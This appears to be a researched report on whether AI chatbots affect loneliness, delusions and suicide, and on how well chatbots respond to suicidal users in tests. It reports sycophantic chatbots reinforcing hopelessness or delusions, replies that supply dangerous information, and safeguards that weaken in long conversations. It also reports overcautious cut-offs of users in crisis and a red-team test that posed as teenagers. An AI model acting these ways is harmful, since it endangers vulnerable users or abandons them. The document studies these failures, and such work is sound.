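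The records don't show how these people came to use ChatGPT that way. Most heavy users' behaviour changed little over three months, but one small group showed more emotional signs and another showed fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the changes. In their survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend.

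Anthropic found a similarly low overall rate for its chatbot, Claude. Its study *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional, and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or role-play. But these are shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who writes to Claude every night about a divorce may also use it all day for work, so emotional conversations would be a small share of their total.

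A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chatbot will lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a personal crisis.

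The more worrying conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People can depend on a chatbot's judgement in this way without being fond of it. Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others, so ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude had changed or different people were leaving feedback.

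### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas, who led the study of manipulative goodbyes, also ran experiments on loneliness with colleagues. A session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quoted the conclusion that companions can work "on par with human interactions", which is a fair description of a single session but not of a friendship.

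The benefit looks weaker in experiments that measured loneliness after weeks of use. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 of its students in their first term. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked to a chatbot designed to be supportive, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

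These results don't necessarily conflict. Kirk and colleagues also found that friendlier models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and there was no measurable improvement in their emotional health. A chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing the circumstances that cause it. That relief still has value for someone who has nobody to talk to.

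*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports on the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, in which 183 participants either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

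Very lonely people may have more to gain. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students, in which those who talked regularly to Replika reported relief. They followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings and getting help with their studies, so the relief may have come as much from the plan as from Replika. There are too few trials with older people to support any conclusion. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants, and its estimate was compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

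Chatbots built for therapy have better evidence behind them, though it concerns symptoms of illness more than loneliness. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on purpose-written therapy dialogues. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. The comparison favors the chatbot, because people on a waiting list get no attention. The researchers also monitored the conversations so that they could step in. Companion apps don't typically have this training or supervision, so the trial is weak evidence that Replika or ChatGPT would have the same effect.

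### Who is most at risk?

The evidence of risk is strongest for people who often discuss personal problems with a friendly or flattering chatbot, especially if they have few other people to turn to. The trials that randomly varied the chatbot's manner support the concern about friendliness and flattery, but the effects were small. The concern about isolated people rests on surveys, whose results conflict.

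Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. However, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, particularly if they had little human contact. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest people. Age, culture and the choice of app may explain some of the disagreement. None of these surveys can show whether AI use affects loneliness and well-being or the reverse.

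The Guangzhou survey also suggests that emotional reliance on a chatbot may matter more than using one for company. Among the older people who used one for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students with good support in real life got more of the benefit and less of the harm. If that pattern holds elsewhere, chatbots will tend to be most helpful to people who already have good support and so have less need of them.

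The public debate centres on teenagers, but they are the group with the least evidence. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned teenagers to use or avoid a companion chatbot, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cautions that findings from adults don't automatically apply to them. Nobody has measured whether the effects are stronger in teenagers, though this is reasonable to expect because they are still learning how friendships work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found accounts of attachment, dependence and disruption to school and social life. Like the protests over GPT-4o, these posts are evidence that such experiences occur but don't establish how common they are.

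Some of the clearest warning signs of AI dependence in teenagers are problems elsewhere in their lives. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, but it surveyed them only once, so it can't show which came first. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that followed adolescents over time. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, partly because troubled adolescents used it to escape or for company, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The researchers collected their data before companion apps became widespread among teenagers, so the result may not hold for teenagers who talk to one every night.

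## Do chatbots contribute to suicides?

Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Clinicians have described patients whose delusions or suicidal thoughts worsened while they were using a chatbot, and some users say a chatbot kept them alive. But no published study appears to have measured whether chatbot users are more likely to die by suicide than similar people who don't use one.

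### How many users show signs of suicidal thinking

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. By 2 November 2026 the number had reached 1.2 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The last column below assumes the shares have stayed the same, which outsiders cannot check.

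| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and ideation) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

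These estimates are rough. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying each kind of conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. Because these conversations are so rare, small detection errors can greatly affect the estimates. Suppose 1,000 of every million users express suicidal intent in a given week. A system that catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake.

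OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but it gave no error rates for its estimates. The estimates could also be too low, since the first row counts only users who were explicit. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved, but they have remained the standard reference. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week.

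Any product with a billion users will have many suicidal users, whatever effect it has, so the 0.15% isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In the US government's national survey for 2023, about 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. These yearly shares of American adults aren't directly comparable with a weekly share of ChatGPT users.

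### Why counting cases cannot settle the matter

The same is true of deaths. A base rate is how common something is in a whole population, before anyone considers a particular cause. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users were otherwise typical, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

- with 800 million users, 800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year
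- with 1.2 billion users, 1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year, or about 2,000 a week.

The true figure could be well above or below this. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's count may include the same person more than once. If a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the expected number would fall to 81,000. Users also differ from the world's population. Few are small children, who almost never die by suicide, and suicide rates vary several-fold between countries.

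A similar calculation works for the United States, where about 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). If chatbot users die by suicide at the same rate as other Americans, more than 20,000 of them do so each year.

Some of the 108,000 will have talked to ChatGPT about dying. If only one in ten did, there would be more than 10,000 such chat records a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The number that becomes public depends on whose relatives search a laptop, speak to a reporter or find a lawyer, so it is a poor measure of how many deaths chatbots cause.

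A large effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 1,080 more or fewer people would die each year. Neither change would stand out in national statistics, which often move by more than 1% from year to year.

None of this rules out that a chatbot contributed to a particular suicide. Many fatal car crashes have ordinary causes, but an investigator still has to examine the brakes to find out whether they failed in a particular crash. Similarly, investigating a suicide requires reading the person's conversations with the chatbot alongside their medical history and what was happening in their life.

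### How a chatbot could add to the risk

A sycophantic chatbot that sides with users in a family quarrel may also agree with them when they say that nothing will ever improve. But the experiments on sycophancy involved everyday conflicts, and it would be unethical to repeat them with people in crisis.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are hard to take at face value. Only a little over 60% of the group had used conversational chatbots, so if the percentages refer to everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users had been encouraged to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported encouragement more often than older ones, and may have been more exposed to it or more inclined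 to read it into a clumsy reply. Comparing their answers with the conversations would help show which explanation is right.

A chatbot that seems cold may also do harm. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, 12 of whom reported stress related to AI. Three of the 12 said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject them or dismiss their feelings. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be careful with safeguards that end a conversation abruptly.

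A chatbot might also supply dangerous information. Research on suicide prevention has long found that deaths fall when dangerous means are harder to get, partly because many crises pass quickly. Access to information could matter for the same reason, and a chatbot can tailor it to one person's questions. The Guardian (2026) reported on an inquest at which the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that ChatGPT had shown some concern about why a man was asking for specifics, but "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". The record shows what ChatGPT told the man, but not whether he would have found the same information elsewhere.

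Finally, confiding in a chatbot could take the place of telling a person. NPR described a 29-year-old American who had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" before she died by suicide. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, though it's also possible that her daughter would have told nobody without ChatGPT.

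Researchers have barely begun to study which of these is more common. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from a chatbot, a friend or a professional if they had suicidal thoughts. The study is a useful start, but it measured intentions, and people in a crisis may act differently.

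### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that raises the risk of suicide. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, because the conversations seem so real and the technology is so hard to understand. The media later began to write about "AI psychosis".

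*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, stresses that this is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It also describes a possible mechanism, which Augustin and colleagues call an "amplification spiral". The chatbot matches the user's language, personalises its replies and tends to agree. Someone who suspects a neighbour of spying might get a sympathetic reply about the neighbour's possible motives, and come back with a more elaborate suspicion.

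Case reports show how hard it is to isolate a chatbot's effect. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected their patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not as the main cause of the psychosis. A case report can establish that something happened and suggest why, but it cannot show how often it happens or whether the patient would have become as ill without the chatbot.

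Østergaard's team also searched the records of a large psychiatric service in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves.

Aarhus University's *New research* calls these cases "only the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, because clinicians write down chatbot use only if it comes up. The university also reports a clear rise in such notes over time, but this would also happen if patients used chatbots more or staff asked about them more often. Østergaard argues that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is sensible medical advice, but the records don't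 establish that chatbots caused harm, because the team did not compare these patients with similar ones who had not used a chatbot.

The order of events can also mislead. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* says that many clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. But someone who is becoming manic also sleeps less and may write more, so a burst of late-night chatting could be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause.

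If risk builds up over long sessions, average use is a poor measure of it. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

### How a chatbot could lower the risk

Some people find it easier to mention suicide to a chatbot than to a person, as several people told Elon University's researchers. For someone who would otherwise have told nobody, putting the thought into words might be a first step towards telling a friend or a doctor. It is unknown whether people usually go on to tell someone.

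A chatbot can also refer a user to a crisis line at the moment they need it, though the user still has to make contact. ChatGPT recommended 988 to the woman in NPR's report, but it isn't clear whether she contacted the service. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

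The best-known evidence that a chatbot's company can help comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024. Thirty of the students, or 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of bereaved families, but they have similar weaknesses. The students could not know what would have happened without Replika, and the survey had no comparison group. It also could not include anyone who had died, so it would have missed any suicides to which Replika had contributed. The students answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

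There is little newer research to replace it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* searched six databases for studies of chatbots that assess suicide risk or help prevent suicide, and found only 11 that met its criteria.

### What counts as a cause

Epidemiologists, who study disease and death in whole populations, ask whether an exposure changes how many people die. They usually express the answer as a relative risk, the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If RR is the relative risk and it is above 1, the share of deaths among exposed people that are extra is:

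(RR − 1) ÷ RR

If the suicide rate among chatbot users were 9 per 100,000 without chatbots and 10.8 with them, the relative risk would be 1.2. One in six suicides among users would then be extra, but nobody could tell from the statistics which ones.

A single correlation would not be enough to show that chatbots contribute to suicides. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, suggested also asking whether the exposure came first, whether more of it brings more risk, whether different studies agree, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. For chatbots and suicide there are plausible mechanisms, and in some cases the heavy use did come first. We don't yet know whether more use brings more risk or whether different studies would agree. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles and sorted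 them into five groups, including conceptual work, tests with invented patients and studies of problematic use, but none of the groups consists of research on suicide rates.

In England and Wales, a coroner investigating an individual death considers whether something probably made a more than minimal contribution to it. In 2022 the coroner Andrew Walker concluded that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14, although research on social media and suicide was still in dispute. Coroners there cannot decide who is legally liable, but they can send reports to organisations that might prevent further deaths. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025) sent one to Google in a case that did not involve a chatbot. Wilkinson said he felt unable to act on his own concerns about AI because its scope was growing so fast. American coroners and medical examiners usually record only the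 medical cause of death and whether the death was, for example, a suicide or an accident.

A US civil court generally asks whether the product was more likely than not a substantial cause of the death, though not necessarily the only one. If statistics were the only evidence, this would roughly require a relative risk above 2, which would mean that more than half of the deaths among users would not have happened without the product. But a court can also read the conversations and hear from doctors and relatives. It could find that a chatbot caused one person's death even if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, or reject a weak claim even if chatbots cause many suicides.

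### A study that could answer the question

An experiment that randomly gave some people a chatbot and others none would need about 4.8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 10.8 suicides per 100,000 people over a year. Researchers also couldn't ethically give suicidal people a product they suspected was dangerous to them. Suicide attempts would be easier to study than deaths because they are far more common. About 1.5 million American adults reported an attempt in 2023, roughly 30 for every death.

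A more practical study would start with people who had died by suicide or needed hospital treatment after an attempt. In a country with good national health records, such as Denmark, researchers could match each of them with several people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history. With legal permission and strict privacy rules, they could then compare the two groups' chatbot use in the preceding months and the chatbots' replies. The comparison group is essential because little is known about normal chatbot use among people with a mental illness. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of German patients seeking psychotherapy, notes that estimates for such patients are largely absent.

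As in the surveys of loneliness, though, people may use chatbots more because their mental health is getting worse. Matching people by past diagnoses would not remove this problem, because two people with the same diagnosis can be in very different states in the same week.

The companies' own A/B tests could help separate a chatbot's effect from its users' existing state of mind, because the companies assign versions at random. Researchers could link past tests to hospital and death records. If suicide attempts were more common with one version, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance, that version would be the likely cause. Many tests are short, so researchers would probably have to combine a number of them, covering millions of people. The results would show whether one design is safer than another, which is the more useful comparison for anyone deciding which guardrails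 to require. They would not show whether having a chatbot is safer than having none.

Outside researchers cannot currently get data that connects a chatbot conversation with what later happened to the person who had it, and the rules planned in California would not provide it. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots there must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but the reports must not include identifying information about users. A bill analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026 would let researchers see data from safety audits, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

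## How well do chatbots respond to suicidal users?

In tests, the leading chatbots of 2026 almost never encourage suicide, and they handle a single alarming message well. They are less reliable in long conversations, where warning signs build gradually, and they often recognise distress without directing the person to human help. Almost all of this evidence comes from invented users, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots' replies keep real people safe.

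### What clinicians look for in a reply

When someone hints at suicidal thoughts, clinicians recommend asking about them directly. Research has found no sign that asking plants the idea, though many people worry that it will. The next step is to learn how urgent the danger is, chiefly whether the person has a plan and intends to act on it soon. Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that ranges from a wish to be dead to preparations for an attempt.

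Even experts find it difficult to judge how urgently a suicidal person needs help. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, stress that people can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, but a chatbot usually has no information about them. The primer quotes an estimate from Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that even among people at high risk, only three or four in 100 die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot that waited for certainty would therefore nearly always respond too late.

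A good reply also withholds information that would make an attempt easier, and connects the person with human help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a trusted friend. It is warm but doesn't agree that the situation is hopeless. A skilled therapist might acknowledge how painful it is to feel like a burden, then ask what evidence there is that the person is one. A sycophantic chatbot is likely to acknowledge the pain without questioning the belief.

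A chatbot that refuses to talk and displays a phone number does not meet this standard. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis can harm them. They also cite research on adolescents with depression or anxiety that found a "warm handoff", in which one professional introduces the patient directly to another, worked better than an electronic referral.

### How researchers grade replies

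In the simplest test, researchers send a chatbot one scripted message and clinicians grade the reply. Because replies vary, researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times. A chatbot that refused every request would never give out dangerous information, but it would also refuse harmless requests. Anthropic therefore tests Claude with harmless questions, such as ones about suicide prevention research, as well as ambiguous and clearly dangerous ones.

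People in distress rarely put everything into one message, so newer tests simulate whole conversations. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a test that the mental health company Spring Health developed with clinicians. It has three steps:

1. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 written profiles that differ in age, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose them. Ten of the profiles carry no suicide risk. The researchers recommend two conversations per profile, each of up to 30 turns.
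2. A second model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, kept a supportive tone and was honest about the limits of AI.
3. The software adds up how often the chatbot followed best practice on each of these five points, and how often it fell slightly or dangerously short.

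The second model replaces clinicians, who would be too slow and expensive for thousands of ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians who independently rated the same conversations had an agreement score of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Belli and colleagues report that the model agrees with clinicians at least as well. This is good evidence that software can apply the clinicians' criteria, but not that replies meeting those criteria prevent suicides.

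### The picture in 2025

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, who also ran the survey of young people's chatbot use, carried out the most careful early test. Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, and the team then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that all three chatbots declined to answer the riskiest questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones.

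Between these extremes, the chatbots erred in both directions. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions that could have helped a person plan an attempt. ChatGPT also declined to name online resources for people with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini declined to give national suicide statistics. The study measured only whether a chatbot gave a direct answer, so its results don't distinguish a thoughtful refusal from a curt one.

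Another study by McBain and colleagues tested judgement instead. They asked the chatbots to rate possible replies to 24 invented people in distress, and compared the ratings with those of suicide experts. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports the scores, where lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals typically do. ChatGPT scored 45.7, close to counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini scored 54.5, close to untrained school staff. All three rated the replies more favourably than the experts did. A chatbot with this bias may recognise a poor reply but still rate it acceptable.

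In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds in ChatGPT, then sent the same requests many times through the API that developers use to build on OpenAI's models. It judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. The requests covered eating disorders and drugs as well as self-harm and suicide. The test shows that a determined teenager could have obtained dangerous answers, but not how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, because the group wrote the requests to provoke failures.

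In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as support for teenagers. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the chatbots responded better than before to messages that openly mentioned suicide, but missed "breadcrumbs", small signs that together would have worried a clinician. The testers rated the risk "unacceptable" for mental health support in general, not just for suicide.

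### How the models of 2026 perform

The models have improved a great deal since then. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers. Many of the 157 simulated users were difficult cases. Transluce graded the models on 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

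In Transluce's tests, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. However, Transluce could test the older models only through their APIs. Those models may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used, where the companies had added other safeguards.

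Most of the remaining failures occurred when a user asked for practical help, such as with writing, and the model treated the request as an ordinary task despite signs that the user was in danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, saying models "aren't great at detecting that". Progress also varies between developers. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, Transluce found that Chinese models were more likely to reinforce delusions and less likely to direct users to other people.

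Even the leading American companies' chatbots often fail to refer users to human help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports on DistressBench, a test by the AI data company Scale AI. In 35% of the test's conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised that the user was in distress but offered no crisis line or similar resource. The problem was worst in longer conversations, where models tended to offer sympathy instead. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes the same pattern. These results don't contradict Transluce's, because referrals can become much more common and still be missing a third of the time.

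The companies also publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category, and better on self-harm in tests of the protections for users under 18. OpenAI builds these tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the scores show progress from one model to the next but not how often ChatGPT fails with real users.

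The scores also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder reported that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable replies about suicide from 77% to 91%. For the same update, an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives a rise from 87% to 93% on a different set of conversations about suicidal or self-harm intent.

Newer models are not always safer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that the model had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the Claude app's hidden instructions. The best recent evidence on Google's Gemini comes from outside tests such as Transluce's. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Gemini was more restrictive than ChatGPT in early 2026. If Google's software flagged a message as a likely sign of suicide or self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources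 and did not continue the conversation, which is close to what clinicians advise against.

### Why long conversations are harder

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that it should have withheld.

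A likely explanation is that, as a chat gets longer, the company's instructions and the user's first warning sign make up less of the text the model bases its reply on, while the model's own friendly replies make up more of it and set a pattern for the next one. To understand a request, the model may also have to connect it with something the user wrote an hour earlier.

Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before. The chance that all 30 replies in a conversation are safe is then 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

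Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of long conversations in which another Claude model plays a user, with a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. A conversation passes only if the Claude model being tested responds appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single risky messages, API | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
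| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. The gap between the first two columns overstates any weakening, because the long conversations are harder by design and offer more chances to fail. But Anthropic's reviewers saw some weakening in their wider safety tests. Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it asked directly about suicidal thoughts more often than the previous model did, but it sometimes reinforced users' fears about seeking help.

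The last column suggests that hidden instructions make a large difference, since the API tests ran without any. But Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the companies' apps than through their APIs. The two tests measured different behaviours in different models, so both results could be right. Anthropic also revised its instructions before launch to correct faults its own testing had found, and those corrections may work better on that test than on someone else's.

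OpenAI has reported progress too, though its figures are hard to interpret. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, it put GPT-5's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by another 50%. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the later test was probably much harder. OpenAI gave no starting point, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. When the warning signs appeared in separate conversations, the improvement was 39%. OpenAI reports further gains for GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger.

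Chatbots can also become too cautious as a conversation goes on. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues, which tested an open-source model called OLMo. As the user gave more signs of suicide risk, OLMo became less likely to invite them to keep talking. A company that fixed only the first problem, by making its model more cautious in long conversations, could make this one worse.

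### Companion apps and mental health apps

Companion apps have done worse than general-purpose assistants in tests, but fewer tests have included them. In an October 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Brewster and colleagues compared how 25 chatbots responded to messages from simulated teenagers in crisis. The general-purpose assistants responded appropriately about four times in five, compared with about one in five for the companions. The crises included sexual assault and drug use as well as suicidal thoughts, so the gap for suicide alone may be different.

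A companion's persona could explain part of this gap. A model instructed to play a moody boyfriend may stay in character when it should ask a serious question. Many companion apps also run on other companies' models but don't always include those companies' safeguards. Meta, for example, offers developers a filter that detects content about suicide and self-harm, but its use is optional. Transluce and Belli et al. tested general-purpose models, so the progress they measured may not have reached companion apps.

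A chatbot designed for mental health isn't necessarily safer. In a test of 29 mental health chatbots, none met the full standard for responding to a crisis, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary for the app maker Veisund. The maker of one such app, Ash, has published better results in *Beyond Simulations*, which examined 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians read the conversations that software had flagged. In every case of suicide risk they found, the user had received crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm had gone without a response. The clinicians did not read the other conversations, so they could not have found any danger that the software had missed.

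### What the tests leave out

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, until the developers told the model playing them to write more like a real person. The profiles are still mostly American and the test is only in English, although indirect references to suicide differ between languages. Each simulated conversation starts afresh and lasts at most 30 turns, whereas the families who have sued describe conversations that went on for months, often with a chatbot that remembered earlier ones.

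VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's words, so a company gets no credit for a crisis banner or a human reviewer. Companies could also train their models to do well on it, since its profiles and grading questions are public.

The largest gap in these tests is that none recorded whether a real user contacted anyone afterwards, or whether they were still in danger a week later. A reply that earns full marks may give someone a crisis line that they never call. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid these services because they fear a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay, and a phone number alone will not change their minds. Someone else might call a friend after a clumsy reply that judges would mark down.

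## What do the lawsuits allege, and how do the companies answer?

Unlike the simulated tests, the lawsuits concern real people, some of whom talked to a chatbot for months. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only one side's account. The families don't have to prove their allegations before filing, and their lawyers choose which messages to quote. The companies usually respond first with condolences and a promise to review the filing, and give their version of the facts much later. The fullest exchange so far concerns Adam Raine.

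### The first suits, against Character.AI

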